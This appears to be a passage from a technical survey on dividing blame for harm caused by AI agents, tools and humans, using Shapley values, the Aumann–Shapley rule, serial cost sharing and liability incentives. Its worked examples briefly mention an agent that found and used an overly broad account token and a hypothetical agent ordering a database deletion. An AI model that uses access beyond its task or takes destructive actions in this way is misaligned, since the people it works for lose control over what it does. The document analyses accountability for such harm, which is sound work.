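*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* applies the Shapley value to the individual actions of language-model agents in three simulations. In the first, ten agents decided how much to work and consume in an economy, and the researchers measured risk by the volatility of inflation. In the second, ten agents traded in a financial market, and the measure was the volatility of market returns. In the third, 20 agents reacted to posts on a social network, and the measure was the spread of opinions.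 With each of five language models, the researchers collected five runs of each simulation in which the risk passed a threshold set by experts.

Each action counted as a party, so an average run had about 340 parties in the economy, 270 in the market and 410 in the social network. Experts chose a safe action as the reference behaviour. To find the risk for a set of actions, the researchers replayed those actions, replaced all the others with safe ones, and let the simulation continue. They estimated the shares from 1,000 sampled orders. In smaller runs with 20 actions, where they could also calculate the exact shares, the estimates typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with them (1 means identical proportions).

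The researchers then replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the final risk fell. They compared the Shapley value with random scores, with two ways of asking a language model to find the fault, and with AgenTracer, another method based on counterfactuals. The table gives the average fall in risk over the five models, in per cent:

| Source of the scores | Economy | Market | Social network |
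|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.5 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Asking a language model (better of two methods) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| AgenTracer | 14.1 | 42.6 | 22.1 |
| Shapley value | 36.8 | 60.2 | 21.8 |

The Shapley value did much better than the alternatives in the economy and the market, and about as well as AgenTracer in the social network. Asking a language model was no better than choosing actions at random. The test somewhat favours the Shapley value, because its scores come from the same kind of re-simulation that the test uses.

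Replacing an action that has a high share also does not always lower the risk. In the economy with the model Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32 per cent, and replacing ten lowered it by only 1 per cent. This can happen because a share averages an action's effect over many combinations of other actions, and the replacement is made in only one of them.

The paper also concludes that a small subset of agents usually drives extreme events. It bases this on the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which is 0 if all agents contribute equally and close to 1 if one agent contributes everything. The coefficients were 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy. But the calculation uses the scores' absolute values, and random scores centred on zero would then give roughly 0.39 for 20 agents and 0.37 for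 ten. The social-network result is therefore no evidence of concentration, and the market result is weak evidence.

### Whether doing more work brings more blame

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* objects that the Shapley value tends to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. Part of the problem goes away if we compare what each party did with what would have happened if it had acted carefully, rather than if it had been absent, because a party that does a lot of the work without making mistakes then gets no share of the blame.

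A busy party that makes mistakes at an ordinary rate still gets a large share of the harm. Suppose one agent handles 900 payments a month and another handles 100. Both make mistakes in 1 per cent of payments, and each mistake costs 10. The busy agent causes a loss of 90 and the other a loss of 10. If the reference behaviour is perfect conduct, the busy agent gets 90 per cent of the total, although the two are equally reliable.

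The analyst can instead set the reference behaviour at the error rate of a competent agent with the same workload. If that rate is one in 100, neither agent gets a share, and the company bears the 100 as a cost of doing business. If the less busy agent gets three payments in 100 wrong, it is responsible for the extra 20 and the busy agent for nothing. This works well if the parties can agree on a competent error rate, which may be difficult for new kinds of agent.

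Weights do not change the shares in this example, because each agent causes its losses alone. They can help when faults combine to cause a harm. If the approver in the payment example had far too many invoices to check, a court might give that person half the weight of each other party. The approver's share would then fall from 37.5 to 24, while the agent's would rise from 60 to 70.5 and the tool's from 22.5 to 25.5.

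The paper's own solution is to sort errors by whether a human would have avoided them and whether the AI asked for help. In the X-ray experiment, it clears the simulated doctor of the 73 avoidable errors because the AI never referred those cases. The Shapley value gives the same result if the AI's reference behaviour is to refer uncertain cases, since a doctor who never saw a case was not at fault in it. The paper assigns the 73 errors jointly to the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism but does not divide them between the two. If different companies were responsible for the AI and the mechanism, they would still need a rule for how much each pays.

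## Dividing the harm by the Aumann–Shapley rule when risk comes in degrees

A harm table records whether each party was at fault, but many faults come in degrees. An agent may make ten unsupervised calls an hour or a thousand, and a tool may return stale details for 1 per cent of suppliers or 20 per cent. The PocketOS agent found a token that gave access to the whole account. A token that gave access to two projects when the work needed one would also have been too broad, and a yes-or-no table would put both tokens in the same row.

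Adding rows for intermediate levels would not solve the problem. With ten possible levels for each of three parties, the table would have 1,000 rows, but the Shapley value would use only the eight in which every party is at either its reference level or its actual level, ignoring how the harm grew between those levels.

The Aumann–Shapley rule takes that growth into account. It comes from a theory that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 about games with infinitely many tiny players. According to *Cost sharing*, researchers applied the theory to telephone charges in 1978, and two papers justified the resulting prices in purely economic terms in 1982.

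### A price for each unit of risk

Let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the expected harm when the parties' risk levels are x₁ to xₙ, and suppose there is no harm when all levels are zero. Party *i* pays

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (tx₁, …, txₙ) dt

The partial derivative is the harm added per unit by a small increase in party *i*'s risk when every party is at the same fraction t of its actual level. The rule averages this derivative over all fractions from 0 to 1 and multiplies the average by the party's actual level, xᵢ, to get its share of the harm. The shares add up to the harm because, as the levels rise together, the rule assigns each bit of extra harm to the party whose rising level produced it.

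Suppose a vendor's agent makes a = 3 thousand calls an hour, using permissions of breadth b = 2 that a company gave it, and the expected harm is ab², or 12. Breadth is squared because broader permissions make a bad call both more likely to reach something valuable and more harmful when it does. The derivative of the harm with respect to a is b². When a and b are both at a fraction t of their full values, this derivative is 4t², which averages 4/3 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the vendor's share is 3 × 4/3 = 4. The derivative with respect to b is 2ab, which is 12t² at the same fraction and averages 4, so the company's share is 2 × 4 = 8.

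| Rule | Vendor (volume of calls) | Company (breadth of permissions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shapley | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Level times marginal harm | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The Shapley value splits the harm equally because there is no harm if either level is zero. It would do the same if the harm were ab or ab¹⁰. Shares under the Aumann–Shapley rule depend on the exponents, so with ab¹⁰ the vendor's share would be only 1/11.

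The last row multiplies each level by its marginal harm at the actual levels, without averaging. This treats every unit as if it did as much harm as the last one. Earlier units did much less, so the shares add up to three times the total harm.

### Fault probabilities as levels

The payment example also fits this formula if each party's level is its probability of being at fault. If the faults are independent, the expected harm is

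15p(A) + 15p(A)p(T) + 45p(A)p(H) + 45p(A)p(T)p(H)

where A is the agent, T the tool and H the approver. The four coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends. With all three probabilities at 1, the harm is 120.

The Aumann–Shapley rule splits each term equally among the probabilities in it. In the last term, for example, the derivative with respect to any one probability is 45t² at fraction t, which averages 15 as t goes from 0 to 1. The agent's share is therefore 15 + 7.5 + 22.5 + 15 = 60, the tool's is 7.5 + 15 = 22.5, and the approver's is 22.5 + 15 = 37.5, the same as their Shapley shares.

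The two rules agree because the harm is linear in each probability. One can produce the Shapley value's random orders by letting each party switch to its faulty conduct at a random moment between 0 and 1. At moment t, each of the other parties has already switched with probability t, and the Aumann–Shapley rule measures a party's marginal harm in that same situation. The rules also agree when the probabilities are below 1. If the approver skips scrutiny on 80 per cent of payments, both assign 52.5 to the agent, 19.5 to the tool and 30 to the approver.

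The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule give different divisions when a probability appears more than once in the formula for expected harm. Suppose a careless agent asks the same tool for the bank details twice, the tool's errors are independent, and the payment goes wrong only if both answers are wrong. The expected harm is then proportional to the agent's fault probability times the square of the tool's error rate. The Shapley value still assigns half the harm to each, but the Aumann–Shapley rule assigns two thirds to the tool.

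### Splitting a party into identical units

The Shapley value would also give the tool two thirds if the analyst counted its two answers as separate parties. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) builds on this connection for levels that come in whole units. Its method treats each unit as a separate player, calculates the Shapley value, and assigns each party the total of its units' shares.

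Splitting a party into identical units therefore leaves its total charge unchanged. If the company in the first example divides its permissions between two subsidiaries, with breadth 1 each, each subsidiary pays 4 under the original formula, and the vendor still pays 4. Under the Shapley value, the charges depend on how many parts the company has:

| Parts of the company | Vendor's Shapley share | Company's total Shapley share |
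|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 8 |

The last row matches the Aumann–Shapley charges. If permissions came only in whole units of breadth, Sprumont's version of the rule would give charges of 5 and 7, however the company divided the permissions. Companies that use this version should therefore fix the size of a unit in their contract.

*Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that, for indivisible units, this is the only method that satisfies additivity, the null-party condition and No Merging or Splitting, meaning that nobody can gain by combining or dividing their demands. A vendor would therefore bear the same total share of the harm whether it ran one agent that made a thousand calls or ten copies that made a hundred each.

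The Aumann–Shapley rule would not settle the dispute over a vendor's model and prompt. The harm needs both, so it depends on the product of their levels, not the sum. Counting them separately therefore still raises the vendor's share from a half to two thirds, as under the Shapley value, so grouping by principal is still necessary.

### When more risk brings a lower charge

The Aumann–Shapley rule gives a vendor a reason to make each unit of its risk less dangerous. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) considered managers in a firm who can change how their products are made. He wanted a product's unit cost to fall whenever its marginal cost falls at every level of output, and he proved that the Aumann–Shapley rule is the only symmetric method that guarantees this. Under the rule, a vendor that reduced the harm each call adds, whatever the other parties' levels, would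 be assigned less of the harm per call.

The problem arises when a party changes how many units it contributes. Suppose one agent can prepare x bad payments per hour and a second can release y per hour. They take turns, so each payment takes 1/x + 1/y hours, and xy/(x + y) bad payments go out per hour. Each payment does one unit of harm.

At x = 1 and y = 1, the harm is 0.50 an hour and each agent's charge is 0.25. If the first agent triples its speed to x = 3, the harm rises to 0.75. The first agent's charge falls to 0.1875, while the second agent's more than doubles, to 0.5625, although its speed hasn't changed.

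The first agent's charge falls because the second agent has become the bottleneck, so preparing payments even faster would add little harm. The price per unit of the first agent's speed drops to a quarter of its earlier value, from 0.25 to 0.0625, while its speed only triples. With y = 1, the first agent's charge is highest at x = 1 and falls towards zero as x grows. A vendor that paid by this rule could therefore save money by making a careless agent faster, although its choice would also depend on its costs and on how the other party responded.

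#### No rule has every desirable property

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, showed that this defect is the price of something else. They looked at rules that satisfy additivity and the null-party condition, and asked which of four further properties can go together:

| Property | Shapley | Aumann–Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the unit of measurement does not change the charges | Yes | Yes | No |
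| Raising a level never lowers that party's charge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interchangeable risks have the same price per unit | No | Yes | No |
| Charges for interchangeable risks have a cap | No | No | Yes |

No other combination is possible. The two payment agents violate the second property, demand monotonicity. The third removes the gain from splitting into identical units. Companies that use an additive rule with the null-party condition therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about a vendor that divides its agents on paper or one that pays less by taking more risk.

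### Serial cost sharing

*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposed the rule in the last column for people who share one technology whose cost depends only on their total demand. The person with the lowest demand pays an equal share of what the cost would have been if everyone had demanded that little. The next person pays the same amount, plus an equal share of the extra cost of raising everyone except the first person to the second-lowest demand. The calculation continues up to the highest demand.

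Suppose three agents make 1, 2 and 3 thousand calls an hour to the same service, and the harm is the square of the total in thousands, 6² = 36. If each had made 1 thousand calls, the harm would have been 3² = 9, so the first agent's share is 3. If the first had made 1 thousand and the other two 2 thousand each, the harm would have been 5² = 25. The second and third agents split the extra 16 equally, so the second agent's share is 3 + 8 = 11. The third agent's share is 11 plus the remaining 36 − 25 = 11, or 22.

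| Agent | Serial | Aumann–Shapley | Serial, if the third agent makes 6 thousand calls | Aumann–Shapley, if the third agent makes 6 thousand calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second | 11 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Third | 22 | 18 | 67 | 54 |

When the third agent doubles its calls, the Aumann–Shapley rule raises the other two agents' charges by half, although they make no more calls. Serial cost sharing assigns the whole increase to the third agent, because under that rule a party's charge never depends on how far other parties exceed its level.

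Friedman and Moulin's version also covers different kinds of risk. All levels rise from zero at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its actual value. In the example of the two payment agents, both levels rise to 1, which costs each agent 0.25, and then only the first agent's level continues to 3:

| Rule | First agent, x = 1 | First agent, x = 3 | Second agent, x = 1 | Second agent, x = 3 |
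|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Serial | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Serial cost sharing raises the levels at the same speed, which only makes sense if they share a unit, such as payments per hour. Calls and permissions have no common unit. With a = 3 and b = 2, the method charges the vendor 6.67 and the company 5.33. If the analyst counts calls in units of two thousand instead of one thousand, the vendor's level becomes 1.5 and its charge falls to 2.25, solely because the unit changed. A vendor would therefore argue for whichever unit reduced its charge.

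Fault probabilities share a scale. In the payment example with all three at 1, they rise together from 0 to 1, so serial cost sharing also gives 60, 22.5 and 37.5. If the approver skips scrutiny on only 80 per cent of payments, the approver's share is 22.1 instead of 30, because only the agent and the tool are charged for the harm added as their probabilities rise from 0.8 to 1.

#### Parties that raise their levels together

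Demand monotonicity concerns one party at a time, but a vendor may control several agents. In *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Sprumont (2004) call for a stronger property, group monotonicity, under which the shares of a group of parties should not all fall when they all raise their levels. Serial cost sharing has this property, but neither the Aumann–Shapley rule nor the Shapley value does. Sprumont (2010) made it the key axiom for the serial method in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*.

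The Shapley value can fail by charging agents less when they are more careless. Suppose a loss of 120 requires a careless approver and at least two unchecked invoices in total from two agents. If each agent leaves one invoice unchecked, all three parties are necessary and each pays 40. If each agent leaves two unchecked, the approver and either agent are enough to cause the loss, so the approver pays 80 and each agent's share falls to 20.

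Serial cost sharing, the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule all charge a party more if its kind of risk is more dangerous. *Fair Allocation of Production Externalities* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2005) calls this the "full responsibility" approach. Under "partial responsibility", only the level of each party's risk counts. With all three fault probabilities at 1 in the payment example, such a rule would charge each party 40, although stale bank details do no harm unless the agent is careless. An approver who never chose to be the last barrier before the money leaves might prefer this, but the rule would also charge a party whose fault never did any harm.

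### Where the levels start and how they rise

The levels can rise from zero to their actual values along many paths. Charging each party for the harm that its own rising level adds will divide the harm completely along any of them, but the charges depend on the path. For the harm of ab² = 12:

| Path | Vendor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Volume rises first, then breadth | 0 | 12 |
| Breadth rises first, then volume | 12 | 0 |
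| Average of these two paths (Shapley) | 6 | 6 |
| Both rise in proportion (Aumann–Shapley) | 4 | 8 |
| Both rise at the same speed until each reaches its level (serial) | 6.67 | 5.33 |

Choosing a path therefore means choosing a rule. The proportional path has the advantage of not depending on the units of measurement, since halfway to the actual level is the same point in any unit. But it does not describe how the accident happened, since the company may have granted the permissions months before the vendor's agent made its first call.

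The shares also depend on the starting point. Zero is a natural start for a fault probability but often not for permissions, because an agent with no permissions can't do any work. If the task needs a volume of 1 and a breadth of 1, the analyst can start there and replace xᵢ in the formula with the excess over the starting level. These necessary levels would have caused a harm of 1 anyway, so only the remaining 11 is divided. The vendor's share is 4.67 and the company's is 6.33, which raises the vendor's share of the divided harm from 33 to 42 per cent.

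Some analysts change the scale on which they measure harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide the extra risk that AI adds to cyberattacks, over a baseline, among the factors behind it. Its models multiply the factors together, so it divides the logarithm of the risk, which turns the product into a sum. None of the four main factors was clearly the main source of the extra risk. In the example with permissions, dividing the logarithm, starting from 1 for each party, would assign 44 per cent to the vendor and 56 per cent to the company.

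Logarithms suit a comparison of factors that each multiply the risk, because the order in which the factors change no longer matters. They are less suitable for dividing a bill, because a logarithm measures proportional growth. A rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200, and the calculation can't start from zero harm.

### Thresholds where harm jumps

The formula fails if harm jumps at a threshold. A little more risk adds no harm on either side of the threshold, and the derivative does not exist at the threshold itself. The integral of the derivative is therefore zero, so the formula assigns no one any share of the harm.

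The usual fix is to replace the jump with a steep but smooth rise, which works well when only the total matters. In the salmon pond, each firm's share is then proportional to the amount it poured in, however steep the rise is. The three firms' shares are 45, 27 and 27 per cent, compared with Shapley shares of 67, 17 and 17 per cent.

The same repair gives absurd results when each factor has its own threshold. Suppose a loss of 120 occurs only if the volume of calls and the breadth of permissions both exceed 1, and the breadth is 2. As both levels rise in proportion from zero, the breadth passes its threshold halfway. If the volume is 1.9, it passes its threshold slightly later and triggers the loss, so the vendor pays almost the whole 120. If the volume is 2.1, it passes first, so the company pays almost everything. The vendor can therefore avoid nearly the entire charge by making about a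 tenth more calls. Under the Shapley value, each pays 60 in both cases.

Real uncertainty about the thresholds removes the problem. If each threshold could independently lie anywhere between 0 and 4 with equal probability, the expected harm is 120 × (a/4) × (b/4), which rises smoothly, and the vendor and the company each pay half. The vendor's charge then rises from 14.25 to 15.75 when the volume goes from 1.9 to 2.1. But if both parties knew the thresholds when they chose their levels, as they would with a published rate limit, there would be no real uncertainty and the Shapley value would be the safer choice.

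### Very large populations

The exact Shapley value is impractical for large groups because it requires the harm for every combination of members, while the Aumann–Shapley rule needs only the harm along one path. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, from May 2026, applies the rule to measure how much each of 1,671,587 real user accounts contributed to the discussion of five topics on the social network Bluesky over 14 days. For a million users, the calculation took about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 15 minutes for a Shapley estimate from 1,000 samples. In three simulations with language-model agents, the two methods agreed on the ranking wherever the Shapley estimate was feasible.

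By the study's main measure of how heated a topic was, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24 per cent of the discussion of one technology topic. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5 per cent of users, the corresponding figure was 48 per cent. The study proves that multiplying the sample's shares by a single factor is guaranteed to correct them only if the measure averages users' separate contributions, with no interaction between users. An investigator therefore can't safely test a few prominent agents out of thousands and scale up the result.

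The speed depends on having a formula for the outcome. The main measure is the logarithm of 1 plus the product of three averages, for followers, posts on the topic and replies received, each on a logarithmic scale. Starting from zero, a user's Aumann–Shapley share is the average of that user's portions of the three totals. A popular account that never posted about the topic still gets a share because it has followers. That may be acceptable in a description of attention, but it would be a poor reason to hold someone responsible for harm. The study states that its shares are not causal claims.

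It also assumes that the measure is smooth and that swapping two users' figures leaves it unchanged. The Aumann–Shapley rule doesn't need the second assumption, which would be wrong for a payment agent and its approver. Starting from the average user instead of zero barely changed the ranking, but working out how much each party owes takes more precision than ranking them.

Without a formula, the investigator has to estimate each derivative by re-running the system with one level slightly higher. With three parties and ten points along the path, this would take 40 settings, compared with eight rows for a full yes-or-no table. Each setting would also need many repeats, since the effect of a small change in level is usually hard to tell from chance.

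### Component shares in CENTRY

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that watches a deployed AI system from outside and continually estimates how much risk comes from its datasets, hardware and models. In their November paper, a component's share is its risk rating times the marginal risk of that rating, divided by the total risk. This is the "level times marginal harm" calculation that came to 36 instead of 12 for the calls and permissions. In CENTRY the shares add up to 100 per cent because Banerjee and Raju assume that doubling all the ratings doubles the risk. Marginal risk is then the same all along the proportional path, so averaging it along the path would not change the shares, and they are Aumann–Shapley shares.

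Their theorem also requires the risk to be smooth everywhere, including where all ratings are zero. Taken literally, this allows only weighted sums of the ratings, so the components cannot interact. If marginal risk is constant along every straight line from zero and continuous at zero, it must be the same everywhere. Banerjee and Raju describe the assumption as reasonable for additive or nearly additive models, not as a general property of AI risk.

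If the theorem exempts the zero point, risks with interactions qualify too, including xy/(x + y). A component's charge could then fall as its rating rose, as the faster payment agent's did. An optional condition in the theorem rules this out by requiring that higher ratings never reduce the total risk and that a higher rating for one component never increases the marginal risk of another. But faults in layered systems are usually complementary, meaning that a higher rating for one component does increase the marginal risk of another.

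The ratings are also uncertain because CENTRY infers them from behaviour. Banerjee and Raju warn that this inference can fail when faults in the data, the hardware and the model look alike from outside. They call the division of risk among components "operational", meaning that it is for monitoring the system and allocating risk budgets. They don't claim that the components act independently or that behaviour alone can identify their separate effects. A company could use such shares to decide which component to inspect first, but it would need re-runs before billing anyone for the harm.

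## Testing whether a rule rewards prevention

A company that expects to pay for a share of the harm can compare that payment with the cost of preventing the harm, so the rule for dividing harm affects how much harm occurs. The rule gives a party the right incentive if preventing its fault saves the party as much as it saves everyone in total, including the victim. A party that saves less may skip prevention that is worth its cost, while one that saves more may pay for prevention that costs more than it saves overall.

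In the payment example, assume that the agent, the tool and the approver have separate principals, and that preventing their faults would cost 70, 30 and 50. (These figures replace the repair costs used earlier.) The total cost of an outcome is what the parties spend on prevention plus the expected harm that remains:

| Who prevents its fault | Spending on prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
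|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Agent | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Tool | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Approver | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Agent and tool | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent and approver | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Tool and approver | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| All three | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The best outcome is for the agent alone to be careful, at a total cost of 70.

### The payment example under four rules

Under strict liability, a party pays its share of the harm even if preventing its fault would have cost more than it was worth. If nobody acts, each party faces this choice:

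| Party | Cost of prevention | Harm it would prevent | Saving with Shapley shares | Saving with scaled marginal charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 70 | 120 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Tool | 30 | 60 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Approver | 50 | 90 | 37.5 | 40 |

Every party would save less than it would have to spend on prevention, so nobody acts and the total cost is 120. A party that expects the others to be careful has even less reason to act, because its own share is then smaller. The agent's principal would have to spend 70 to prevent a harm of 120, but under the Shapley value it would save only 60. The other 60 would be saved by the tool's vendor and the approver's principal, who would no longer have to pay their shares.

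The unscaled marginal rule removes this problem. When a party becomes careful, it pays for prevention but no longer pays its marginal charge, which equals the harm its care prevents. Its own cost therefore changes by the same amount as the total cost. For example, if nobody else acts, a careful agent saves its principal 120 − 70 = 50, and the total cost falls by the same amount.

The best outcome is then an equilibrium, meaning that no party can reduce its own cost by changing only its own conduct. But there are also two worse equilibria. If only the approver is careful, the agent's charge is 30 and the tool's is 15, so prevention isn't worthwhile for either, and the total cost stays at 80. If only the tool is up to date, the agent's charge is 60 and the approver's is 45, again less than prevention would cost them, and the total cost stays at 90.

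The total cost would fall from 90 to 70 only if the agent started being careful and the tool's vendor stopped updating its records at the same time. Either change alone would raise it. The equilibrium the parties reach may depend on who acts first, so a contract that uses this rule should also specify who is expected to act.

A negligence rule that requires care only of the agent gives the best result. The tool's vendor and the approver's principal owe nothing regardless of what they do, so they spend nothing on prevention. If the agent is careless, its principal pays the whole 120. Spending 70 on care is cheaper, so the agent is careful, and this outcome is the only equilibrium.

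However, the authority must know whose care to require. The total cost would be 80 if it required care only from the approver and 90 if it required care only from the tool, the same as in the two worse equilibria of the marginal rule. If it required care from all three and divided the harm by the Shapley value, each party would face the same choice as under strict liability, and nobody would be careful.

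*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party the rule leaves without liability will invest too little in prevention. In the payment example, too little prevention by the tool and the approver is harmless as long as the agent is careful. It becomes a problem if the authority requires care of the wrong party, or if the agent's principal cannot pay.

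### Two polluters and full compensation

Redundant faults need a different test case, because the danger with them is that the charges are too small. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives an example in which two firms can pollute a river. If both do, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth 1, and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49. The best outcome is for neither to pollute, at a total cost of 98. The total is 100 if both pollute and 49 + 70 = 119 if only one does.

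Suppose a negligence rule requires care of both firms and uses marginal charges. If both are careful, neither wants to start polluting, because it would pay for 70 fish and care costs only 49. But if both already pollute, neither wants to stop. The other firm's pollution would have killed 70 fish anyway, so each pays for only 30, which is less than the cost of care. The victim then receives 60 for a loss of 100.

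The waste in this example is only 2, the difference between 100 and 98. If care cost 31 instead of 49, both firms could still pollute, raising the waste to 38, the difference between 100 and 62.

Under the Shapley value, each firm would pay 50 if both polluted, the average of 30 and 70. Taking care would cost a firm 1 less than that. If one firm took care, the other would have to pay for all 70 fish if it polluted, so it would take care too. The only equilibrium is therefore for both firms to take care, which is also the best outcome.

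Lando and Schweizer explain the difference with what they call the compensation principle. If a negligence rule sets the required care at the level that minimises total cost, and always compensates the victim fully for the harm above what would remain with that care, then every equilibrium is efficient. The proof is short. In an equilibrium, no party can be paying more than the cost of the required care, because it could take that care and owe nothing. Adding this up over all the parties gives

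spending on care + damages ≤ cost of the required care

Full compensation means that the damages are at least as large as the extra harm, so

spending on care + harm ≤ cost of the required care + harm that remains with it

The right-hand side is the lowest possible total cost. The left-hand side cannot be lower, so the two must be equal.

The proof does not depend on how the negligent parties divide the damages. Equal shares, Shapley shares and percentages set by a court would all work, provided they cover the loss. So the compensation principle is a reason to compensate the victim fully, but not to prefer the Shapley value to other rules that do so. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test partly for other reasons, including that it satisfies fairness axioms and can express degrees of causation.

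That is useful when investigators can't fill in the whole harm table. Lando and Schweizer point out that holding the negligent parties jointly liable for all the harm they caused together also gives the right incentives for care. But a party that contributed little may have to pay a lot, which is unfair and could discourage it from doing useful work at all.

#### When one party's care makes another's more useful

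Care interacts in the opposite way to faults. In the payment example, the faults are complementary, but one party's care substitutes for another's, because an up-to-date tool prevents no further harm if the agent is already careful. In the river example, the faults are partly redundant, but each firm's care makes the other's more effective. One firm's care saves 30 fish if the other firm pollutes and 70 if the other firm is also careful.

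When one party's care can substitute for another's, the main risk is that the wrong party takes care, or that each party's share of the responsibility is too small to make anyone take care. Each party may wait for the others when their care is complementary. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) models a chain of firms under strict liability, where more preventive investment by one firm makes investment more worthwhile for the others.

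Lando and Schweizer prove that marginal charges are enough under a negligence rule when the faults are complementary, because the charges then add up to at least the harm. In the payment example, a negligence rule with the right standard also removes the marginal rule's two worse equilibria, since only the agent is ever liable. When the faults are redundant, the charges add up to less than the harm, and some costs of care lead to an inefficient equilibrium as well as the efficient one.

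For redundant faults, strict liability with Shapley shares can have the opposite defect and reward useless care. Suppose that, for the two interchangeable agents that both clear a bad invoice, prevention costs 55 for the first and 200 for the second. Making only the first agent careful would not reduce the harm, so the best outcome is for neither to take care, at a cost of 120. But the first agent's principal can avoid a share of 60 by spending 55. The second agent's principal then pays the full 120, which is still less than 200, and the total cost rises to 175.

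#### Faults that cancel each other

Sometimes one fault reduces the harm from another. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would have killed the patient and a nurse who forgets to give it. The patient survives, but gets worse for lack of treatment. If death is a loss of 10 and the setback a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley share is 5, the average of the harm the doctor's fault adds when the nurse is careful (10) and when the nurse forgets (0). The nurse's share is −4, the average of the harm the nurse's fault adds when the doctor is careful (1) and when the doctor prescribes the wrong drug (−9). Damages cannot be negative or exceed the loss, so the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing.

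The NESS test gives the opposite result because it is based only on the injury that happened. The nurse's omission caused the setback, so the nurse pays and the doctor does not. The same pattern could occur in an AI system if an agent ordered the deletion of a database and a faulty tool failed to delete it. A rule based only on the damage from the tool's failure would give the agent's developer no reason to fix the more dangerous fault.

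#### How likely the bad equilibrium is

A bad equilibrium can exist without the parties ending up in it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that marginal charges always leave an efficient equilibrium, and many economists concluded that courts did not need to go beyond but-for causation. Lando and Schweizer reply that experiments on similar coordination problems give reason for concern. In one, most people at first made the choice that corresponds to negligence and moved towards care only over repeated rounds.

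They also concede that the bad equilibrium may disappear if accidents are rare and independent, because two negligent acts will seldom coincide. A careless party would usually be the only one at fault and have to pay for all the harm. This is less reassuring for AI agents that run on the same model, since they may well make the same mistake on the same input.

### When nobody can see who took care

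A negligence rule works only if the authority can tell who was careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm from AI systems is often hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Sometimes outsiders can observe only the total harm.

In the river example, suppose that a court can count the dead fish but cannot tell who polluted. Each firm will take care only if it expects to pay at least 49 more when 70 fish die than when none do, because otherwise it saves money by polluting. Together, the firms would have to pay at least 98. But the loss is only 70, so if the payments must equal the loss, no division of it would lead both firms to take care. With an equal split, a firm that polluted alone would pay only 35, and both would pollute.

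This is a small version of a theorem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982). "Moral hazard" means that people take less care when others bear part of the loss and nobody can observe what they do. In the theorem, a team divides its output among its members. Each member chooses how much effort to make, and effort is a burden to the member who makes it, but only the total output is visible. No rule that always divides the whole output, and no more, among the members can make the most efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

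Border (2004) works through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the efficient level, a little more effort costs a member as much as it adds to the output. Suppose that one of three members cuts back and output falls by 1. That member also saves about 1 in effort, so deterring the cutback requires a pay cut of about 1. Because nobody knows who cut back, all three must lose about 1 each, or about 3 in total, but there is only 1 less to distribute. The same reasoning applies to a loss that several companies share.

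#### Letting an outsider take the difference

The solution is to collect more than the harm. In the river example, each firm could pay 50 whenever any fish died. If one firm polluted, the two would pay 100 in total for a loss of 70, and someone outside the group would have to receive the extra 30. As long as the other firm took care, each firm would rather spend 49 on care than pollute and pay 50. Holmstrom argues that this gives a principal a role in a team, because someone has to run incentive schemes whose payments do not balance.

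*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes two problems with such a scheme. After a bad result, the members would all prefer to cancel the penalty and share what is left, so they need an outsider with a claim to the money. That outsider profits from bad results and may try to cause them. In the payment example, an insurer or platform that kept the surplus of 150 from the unscaled marginal charges would have little reason to help the parties prevent the next accident.

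This kind of penalty also doesn't guarantee care. If both firms pollute, each pays 50. A firm that stopped alone would pay 49 for care and still owe 50 for the fish the other firm killed, so both firms polluting is a second equilibrium.

Rasmusen shows that exact division can work if the members dislike risk strongly enough or can afford large penalties. After a bad result, a lottery could punish one member and reward the rest, or punish everyone but one. The chance of a ruinous penalty deters each member, and the payments still balance. Courts seem very unlikely to do this, and large companies probably mind the risk less than the people in the model.

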